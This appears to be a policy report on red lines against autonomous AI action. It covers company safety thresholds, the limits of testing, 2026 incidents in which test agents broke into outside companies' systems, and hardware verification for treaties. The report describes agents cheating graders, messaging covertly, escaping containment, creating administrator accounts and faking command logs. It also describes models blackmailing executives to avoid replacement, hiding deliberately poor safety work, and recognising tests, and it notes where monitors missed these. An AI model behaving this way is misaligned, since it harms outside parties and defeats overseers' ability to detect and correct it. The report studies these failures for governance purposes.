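The agents' own reports gave a different impression. Both agents had repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. An inspector who relied on such reports would overestimate what the agents could do. An inspector could also underestimate an agent if a company wanted to stay below a threshold.

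Epoch's test also goes out of date quickly. By the time Owen and Bye published, OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the human paper. Neither model fully matched the human result, though, which suggests that agents have trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided the problem by using two papers that were not yet public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. The agent did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the papers graded its work as they would a conference submission and gave it 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In both projects the agent dropped its most ambitious aims within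 ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, it mostly added caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work, but Kirgis and colleagues have released material so that other experts can judge it.

Agents do far better on tasks with a fixed score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a smaller model, including deception and flattery. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the type of task probably explains the contrast with the rejected papers.

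Even fixed scores need careful interpretation. METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

All these tests measure whether an agent can do research alone, which limits their use for a red line on self-improvement. A laboratory where people choose the questions and agents do the engineering could speed up its research a great deal even while its agents kept failing Kirgis and colleagues' test.

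### What the companies promise

The leading companies have published thresholds of their own. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised that, as a last resort, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies with such thresholds in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first in the same month as the summit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready in time.

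The thresholds most closely related to independent action now concern AI research and development (R&D). They appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Threshold | Promise on reaching it | Can development continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 version | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess models' behaviour, pursue ambitious security research, and publish risk reports with outside review | Yes, unless one of two conditions about competitors applies |
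| OpenAI, April 2025 version | "High" and "Critical" levels of AI self-improvement | At High, no deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk; at Critical, safeguards during development too | At Critical, only with sufficient safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 version | Critical levels for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research | Make a safety case, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level before external or high-risk internal use | Yes, with adequate security for the weights |

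None of these is a red line, and Anthropic's promise to delay is especially narrow. It applies if Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its closest competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. In other cases the company "would strongly consider" a pause. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. That argument is serious, and is also the usual one for a treaty, but the resulting promise is weaker than the one made in Seoul.

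Replication, the clearest candidate for a red line, has largely dropped out of these policies. In 2023 Anthropic treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later the company made it a "checkpoint", which would lead to further evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but no longer require them automatically. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought the levels of ability it had first considered made those safeguards necessary. According to Air and colleagues, the February 2026 version dropped replication from the relevant thresholds altogether. OpenAI made replication and preventing shutdown "research" categories in April 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, so they no longer hold up a release. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does include loss of control among its risk tiers. Google DeepMind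 has no level for replication, though it tracks stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances).

The companies therefore relaxed this trigger while replication in tests went from rare to routine under easy conditions. They may be right that the ability to replicate does little harm on its own. But if governments want a line on replication, they can't simply adopt one the companies already observe.

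The thresholds for AI research are hard to apply. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year, so if models normally became nine times better in a year by some measure, the threshold would be about 81 times better in a year. It compares the current pace with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, steady progress does not count even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. METR's November estimate of a doubled pace comes close, but it covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall capabilities.

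OpenAI's Critical level refers to a "superhuman research-scientist", but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company does not explain how this would differ from the superhuman performance models already show in narrow areas. The critique adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and hacking abilities before release, but nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement.

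Outside testing leaves some doubt about where a line lies. After an OpenAI model escaped a test in July 2026 and attacked another company, experts quoted in Fortune (2026) disagreed on whether the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. One thought the level might require a more severe type of security flaw than the one the model had exploited.

Google DeepMind can use information about its own pace of research, as well as tests, to decide whether it has reached a level. This is sensible, since the company sees its own work better than outsiders do, but it makes the decision hard for them to check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the reliance on internal judgement. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both research levels as not reached.

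### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 3,000 times and sees no violation. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 0.001, or 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. When no run shows a violation, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound.

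If customers then run the model a million times a day, the clean test is compatible with anything from zero violations a day to about 1,000, which is a rate of 0.1%. To lower that upper bound to one violation a day, the evaluator would need three million clean runs, and to lower it to one a year, about 1.1 billion. A company could probably find and reverse a thousand small unauthorised purchases, but one copy that nobody can find may be permanent, so a regulator could accept only a very low rate of replication.

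The calculation also assumes that the evaluator notices every violation. If half go unnoticed, the bound doubles. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found none. The same formula gives an upper bound of about 0.11%, but that bound covers only cases in which a model wrote down its intention and the monitor recognised it.

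A clean result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, failed all 85 of the replication attempts that Air and colleagues counted, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at about 3.5%. GPT-5.4 came out four months later and succeeded in a third of its attempts.

Repeated failure is also weaker evidence than success because one verified success proves that a system has an ability, while failures show only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and budget the evaluator supplied. On a standard programming test in late 2024, AISI found that the best software built around a model raised the success rate by almost 40%. Someone who steals a model, or downloads an open-weight one, may put in more effort than the evaluator did.

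OpenAI said of its hacking tests in 2026 that it "cannot rule out" a critical level of ability, and that may be the most a company can honestly conclude. A red line that depends on capability has to specify whether that result counts as a breach. If it does, developers will lose models that might have been harmless, but if it doesn't, they will have a reason not to test thoroughly.

### Models that recognise a test

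The upper bound applies to real use only if the test runs are a fair sample of it. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass a billion runs and still behave badly in real use.

In a few cases, AISI has seen models notice that they were being evaluated and act differently. It has also confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier, can subtly underperform when told to. It had not caught a model doing so without being told to. Uuk and colleagues thought that the evidence up to mid-2025 tilted slightly against models having situational awareness, partly because tests could not distinguish a model's knowledge of itself from facts it had memorised. Anthropic nonetheless warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable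 check, because newer models do more of their work without writing it down.

Recognizing a test can also distort results in the opposite direction. A model that treats a contrived scenario as a game might do things it would not do in real use, so some alarming laboratory results may overstate the danger.

More realistic tests would reduce both errors, but only up to a point. The most realistic test of replication would release a model onto the open internet to see whether it spread, and no responsible researcher would run it. Uuk and colleagues think this limits the evidence available about the most dangerous abilities. Regulators who wait for proof from realistic conditions before acting will probably not get it until a model actually escapes.

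### Who should have to prove what

One answer is to put the burden of proof on developers, as the Beijing statement does. Company policies have moved some way towards this. In 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement for an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from its thresholds, and it now recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety. Developers know how they trained a model, have full access to it and can pay for more tests, so it is reasonable for uncertainty to count against them.

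The main objection is that nobody can prove that an ability or tendency is absent, so a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban on frontier models. Some supporters of a red line would welcome a ban, but for anyone else, the rule has to state how much proof is enough. Aircraft makers show that they meet their one-in-a-billion limit by calculating the risk, largely from the failure rates of individual parts and the number of backups, rather than by flying for billions of hours. Engineers have no comparable parts list for the inside of an AI model.

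Tests can come closer to showing that a model's surroundings would keep it from crossing the line. A developer might argue that its system is unable to replicate, has no tendency to, or has no opportunity to. Air and colleagues' results have made the first argument much harder to make for the best models, and the second rests on tests that the model may recognise as tests. The third is more promising. A developer can test the locked accounts, network limits and alarms around its own systems by having a capable model attack them, then fix what fails and show an inspector the results. Anthropic expects the argument to shift from limits on ability towards monitoring, restricted access and code review, along with evidence about the model's behaviour. The argument from opportunity works only while the developer controls where the model runs, so it can't be used for open-weight models.

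Somebody also has to judge whether the developer's argument is good enough. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different views of good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ultimately decide. Under its present policy, the chief executive and a senior safety officer make the final decision on each risk report. The policy requires an outside review if the report covers a model that has passed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review, which may be public or private. In either case, reviewers can criticise the report but cannot stop a release.

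METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a model for broader outside scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess, over one month, the risk from AI agents working inside their companies, including the risk that agents might start running outside the company's control. Such an assessment covers the period before release, when a company may already be using its most capable systems for its own research. The companies took part voluntarily, but a treaty that put the burden of proof on developers would have to give an outside body the power to reject their case.

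## Have AI systems already acted outside human control?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their AI models had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. No company reported that a model had copied itself, and all the runs at OpenAI and Anthropic had ended by the time those companies published. Whether AI has already acted outside human control therefore depends mostly on whether the definition requires only that a system exceed its authority, or also that people be unable to stop it.

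All the break-ins began in cybersecurity tests. In these tests, the developer usually gives a model a target machine and asks it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Developers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking because they want to measure the model's full capability. Such a test is safe only if the model cannot reach systems outside the test.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

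The most serious case began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI restarted a set of tests called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw, and that its instructions warned that any other method would fail. The three investigators, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked inside OpenAI for six days. They cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method.

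OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. But the agents shared an internal store of software packages, and those stuck on impossible tasks found they could leave one another messages there. Some also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

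The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the grader. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that its task did not cover Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

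Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July. By the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported. OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' traffic then crashed the package store on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing, and agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July.

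On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator access to part of its research network. It stopped the tests, connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July it had reported that the main model's whole family was shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version running. OpenAI does not suggest that any agent had hidden this version. The company needed more than a week to find everything it had to switch off, which is a good reason to require an up-to-date record of running systems.

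OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to the company's own safeguards and to four faults in the models' behaviour: cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting one another's goals. OpenAI had trained the main model, a research model it never intended to release, to be persistent and to collaborate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the training may also have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

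The investigators' account has weaknesses. They could not question the main model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They say they might not have noticed if it had misled them. OpenAI's own report agrees on the main events, but it drew partly on the investigators' work, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

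### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it published on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, which the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Irregular, an outside security firm, had built all four tests. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. The prompts also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

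Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the model was preparing another when its session timed out.

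In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then worked out that they were real and stopped. It may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most replays of the episode. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so. Giving the model a way to quit the test might have prevented this. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

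When Anthropic published in July, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' values. By September it also blamed the models for reading evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing their task recklessly. Part of the evidence for this comes from an experiment in which researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its own run one at a time. The model classified 79% of them as coming from real systems, but during the run its reasoning had clearly done so only about 1% of the time.

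The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. Telling it outright that the machine was on the public internet, however, stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when it came last, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. A limit set at the start of a long job may therefore be much less effective by the end.

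Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK's AISI, which reported the case on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Meta and Google

The Meta and Google cases came out through the press, and much less is public about them. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a test. According to a report by The Information, summarised in Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, the model also changed that company's internal systems. A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

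Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' servers in May, also during a test by Irregular. A faulty setup was again the cause, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), which reports that the models retrieved no information. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins only at the end of July and decided it did not have to make them public. Google confirmed them in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

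The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all involved the same firm, Irregular, so they may partly reflect its mistakes and are hard to treat as independent evidence about three companies' models. But each model still attacked real systems once it could.

### Two cases without an escape

A model can also act against its developer's wishes without leaving the environment it works in. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which sixteen leading models from several developers worked as email agents at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent read that an executive would replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

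The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates do not predict how often an office agent would blackmail anyone. Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it wrote that it was a test, so the models were not simply playing along with an obvious test. Anthropic later reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards did not blackmail anyone in this test. That is encouraging, although newer models may recognise such a famous scenario.

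In the other case, a model did poor work without disclosing it, and possibly on purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when the work was framed as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks framed as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

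OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. It thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. But the secrecy undermines human control, because staff cannot correct a decision they don't know the model has made. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company has not found its exact cause.

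### Which bans would these cases have breached?

The table sorts the cases by three meanings of acting independently: working within granted authority, exceeding it, and acting in a way that people cannot stop. It also applies three possible bans to each case.

| Case | Kind of independence | Ban on replication | Ban on exceeding authority | Ban on systems that cannot be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
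| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Exceeded authority, for days without OpenAI's knowledge | No breach | Breach | Arguable until OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Claude Mythos 5, PyPI | Exceeded authority | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Exceeded authority, on a false assumption | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| Anthropic's research model | Exceeded authority, then stopped unprompted | No breach | Breach | No breach |
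| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Exceeded authority after failing to quit | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| Claude Mythos 5, AISI test | Exceeded authority | No reported breach | Breach | No reported breach |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Exceeded authority | No reported breach | Breach | No reported breach |
| Google's Gemini | Exceeded authority | No reported breach | Breach | No reported breach |
| Blackmail experiments | Exceeded authority, in a fictional setting | No breach | Breach if real | No breach, though the aim was to avoid replacement |
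| GPT-6 Astra | Worked within its authority but hid poor work | No breach | Unclear | No breach, but harder to correct |

The results in the authority column depend on whose permission counts. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where Claude could search, so a lawyer could argue that Claude never exceeded its instructions. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular had the right to authorise an attack on a stranger's computers. A ban on entering a system without its owner's consent would cover every break-in in the table, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. An investigator could also prove a breach from server logs, without interpreting the model's reasoning.

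A ban on replication would not have covered any of these cases, including the OpenAI attack, which had some of the effects that people fear from replication. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Later, agents running on a different model found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. The project continued after the agents that began it had stopped running, but OpenAI had launched every agent, so an inspector would have found no unauthorised copies.

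It is harder to decide whether anyone lost the ability to stop the OpenAI agents. OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time, but for almost two weeks it did not know it needed to. A company that doesn't know what its agents are doing arguably has no reliable control over them, so the incident may count as loss of control under the EU's wording. It does not count under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off.

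### A crossed line or a series of faulty tests?

Those who think the line has been crossed can point out that OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. No person chose Hugging Face as a target. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and continued, and Hugging Face noticed it a week before OpenAI did. If a company's employees had done the same, few people would say the company had them under control just because it could have dismissed them.

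Others argue that people built bad tests and the models did roughly what the tests encouraged. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI incident was mainly a failure of containment and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Constellation Research, in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, points out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have hacked anyone without prompting, and doubts that the models are escaping on their own. Developers had told the models to hack and had removed the safeguards. Anthropic says that its models pursued only the exercise they had been given, and that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

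This explanation fits the Google and Meta cases reasonably well, based on what is public, but it fits the OpenAI case less well. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors gave Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out through a previously unknown flaw. A faulty setup is also a weak excuse when the developer is responsible for it. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". By December, the European Commission was reportedly preparing to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI.

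On this evidence, AI systems have already crossed a line against exceeding their authority in the real world. They have not crossed a line against replication, and none has yet kept running after its developer tried to shut it down. It is still disputed whether the models would behave similarly outside badly built hacking tests.

Replaying the incidents under better conditions would help settle this. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. This supports the view that the setup was to blame, but such a reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. A hundredfold cut in the 700 attackers would still leave about seven, and single agents made several of the key discoveries. Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of replays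 of the Mythos 5 scenario, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5 itself. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true of the replays.

Records of ordinary work would be more informative, because nobody has asked those agents to hack anything. If agents doing accounts or customer service also broke into systems they had no right to enter, poor test design could not explain it. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary work. Claude's attempt to use administrator powers for a read-only billing request was a mild example. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred. Those transcripts could show whether the incidents belong to a wider pattern.

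It also matters whom the agents were trying to deceive. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of commands in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts they examined. All the fakes they found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated grader. Agents could use the same tools to mislead a human investigator, though, and evidence that they had used them to hide from staff would greatly strengthen the case that they were out of control.

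The strongest evidence would be how agents respond when they know that a person is trying to stop them. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some agents waited for access to return, and one told the others that its credentials no longer worked. This looks more like a response to an error than resistance. But other agents found a new way onto the internet within days of OpenAI's repairs in early July, though it is unclear whether any of them understood that people had closed the old one on purpose. The transcripts from 14 to 20 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own network and staff began to shut them down, might provide that evidence, but the independent investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

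## How could states check that others comply?

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies' own logs or from investigators the companies let in. A government checking on a rival could not count on either. It would need its own way to check that the rival was keeping an agreement, and it would have to plan for a well-funded state trying to cheat.

AI chips are the easiest thing for such a government to track, because only a few factories make them and each chip has a serial number. Large data centres are also fairly easy to find, since they use a lot of electricity and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Nobody can see a training run from outside, but it uses thousands of chips for weeks. A finished model is harder to track, because it is a file that fits on a portable drive and a copy can run on a few chips in any country. Behaviour is the hardest to check,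 because inspectors can test only a sample of it and, according to a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, recent models are getting better at distinguishing tests of their conduct from tests of their ability.

The red line on independent action mostly concerns running copies of AI systems and how they behave, but most verification research concerns chips and training runs. A treaty would therefore depend heavily on how far controlling hardware can substitute for controlling what the systems do.

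### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Researchers in this field measure computing power in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a more realistic figure. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

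A developer could do this with 100,000 chips in 29 days. The table compares this run with one a hundred times smaller. The estimates of power and visibility are based mainly on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| H100-class chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations | What gives the site away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Its size, power supply and cooling, which are hard to conceal |
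| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 9.5 months | 3 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unless someone hides them |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Very little, because hospitals and hotels have similar coolers |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 79 years | 9.5 months | Almost nothing, because it fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 chips or more. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and heavy cooling equipment looks out of place on a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single open-source analysis with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses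 use as much power as a hundred-chip site.

These estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations is therefore possible but would probably take most of a year at a site near the limit of what satellites can detect.

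Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies 1,000 gigabytes, and sixteen H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. One copy of a very large model could therefore run on sixteen chips in a back room, drawing about 16 kilowatts. An escaped copy would not need the many thousands of chips that a company uses to serve millions of customers.

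### Registering and tracking chips

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared computing work is what its operator says it is and, starting from a list of chips, checking that there is no undeclared work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from 2025, would give each state 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, with its location and the chips' serial numbers where available. The state would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, which would stop states from reporting working chips as broken and then using them in secret.

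New chips are easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a small number of factories could log nearly every new chip. China is building up its own supply chain, so its factories would have to admit inspectors too.

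The simplest way to cheat would be not to declare chips sold before the treaty. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide, but a million chips could fill 100 secret sites with 10,000 chips each.

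A chip could also report its own position. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which servers around the world send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that signs the replies, because a machine elsewhere can then answer in the chip's place. Current chips probably do not protect their keys well enough against a state. A paper register needs no new technology, but it would expose how much computing power a country has and where. The draft treaty presents this as an advantage because other states could more easily disable a violator's chips, but the military of the country that filed the register would probably see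 it as a list of targets.

### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors could start work as soon as governments let them in. They would count the chips against the register and install cameras to check that none left the building. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. But inspectors could not tell just by counting or looking at the chips whether they were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

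Inspectors could check that chips are not being used for large training runs by restricting the connections between them. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about changes to the model's weights, but they send much less when generating text. An agreement could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but allow each group only a slow connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers, but they could not efficiently combine for a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see anyone's code.

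Researchers are making progress on training over slow connections, and better methods would weaken this check. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip centre in the table, but each would use about 5 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably.

Foreign inspectors in a data centre are also a security risk, because they might steal a model or learn how to attack the building's network. The draft treaty bars them from taking away data or storage devices, and it allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military ones. That concession may be necessary to get any agreement, but it also makes forbidden chips easier to hide at those sites.

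Commercial secrets make inspection difficult even when the inspector is friendly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove details that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions because readers were willing to take its word for them. The United States and China would be unlikely to take the word of each other's inspectors.

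### Records kept by the hardware

Alternatively, the machines could keep records that reveal less than an inspector would see. A chip with suitable security features could log which program it ran and for how long, then sign the log so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Inspectors might receive only a summary, such as the total number of operations in each job. If the technology worked, it would give the clearest view of how a declared data centre used its chips and expose the fewest secrets.

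Both sides would have to trust the chip. Its owner might break the security, or its designer might have built in a hidden weakness. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, so China would want strong evidence that the logs were accurate and that the feature was not a back door for American spies. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the method's severe security challenges, and note that states might have to replace insecure chips. The draft treaty cites an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could withstand attacks by a capable state, and producing the new chips or retrofitting old ones would take longer.

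Separate devices could avoid some of this, because both governments could examine them and attach them to existing chips. A network tap would record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. A more elaborate design, FlexHEG, puts a secure processor next to the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

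Progress since then has been partial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such mechanisms as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, which would remove one of the hardest requirements, a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to interpret the records, and the method cannot reveal undeclared clusters.

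### Re-running a sample of the work

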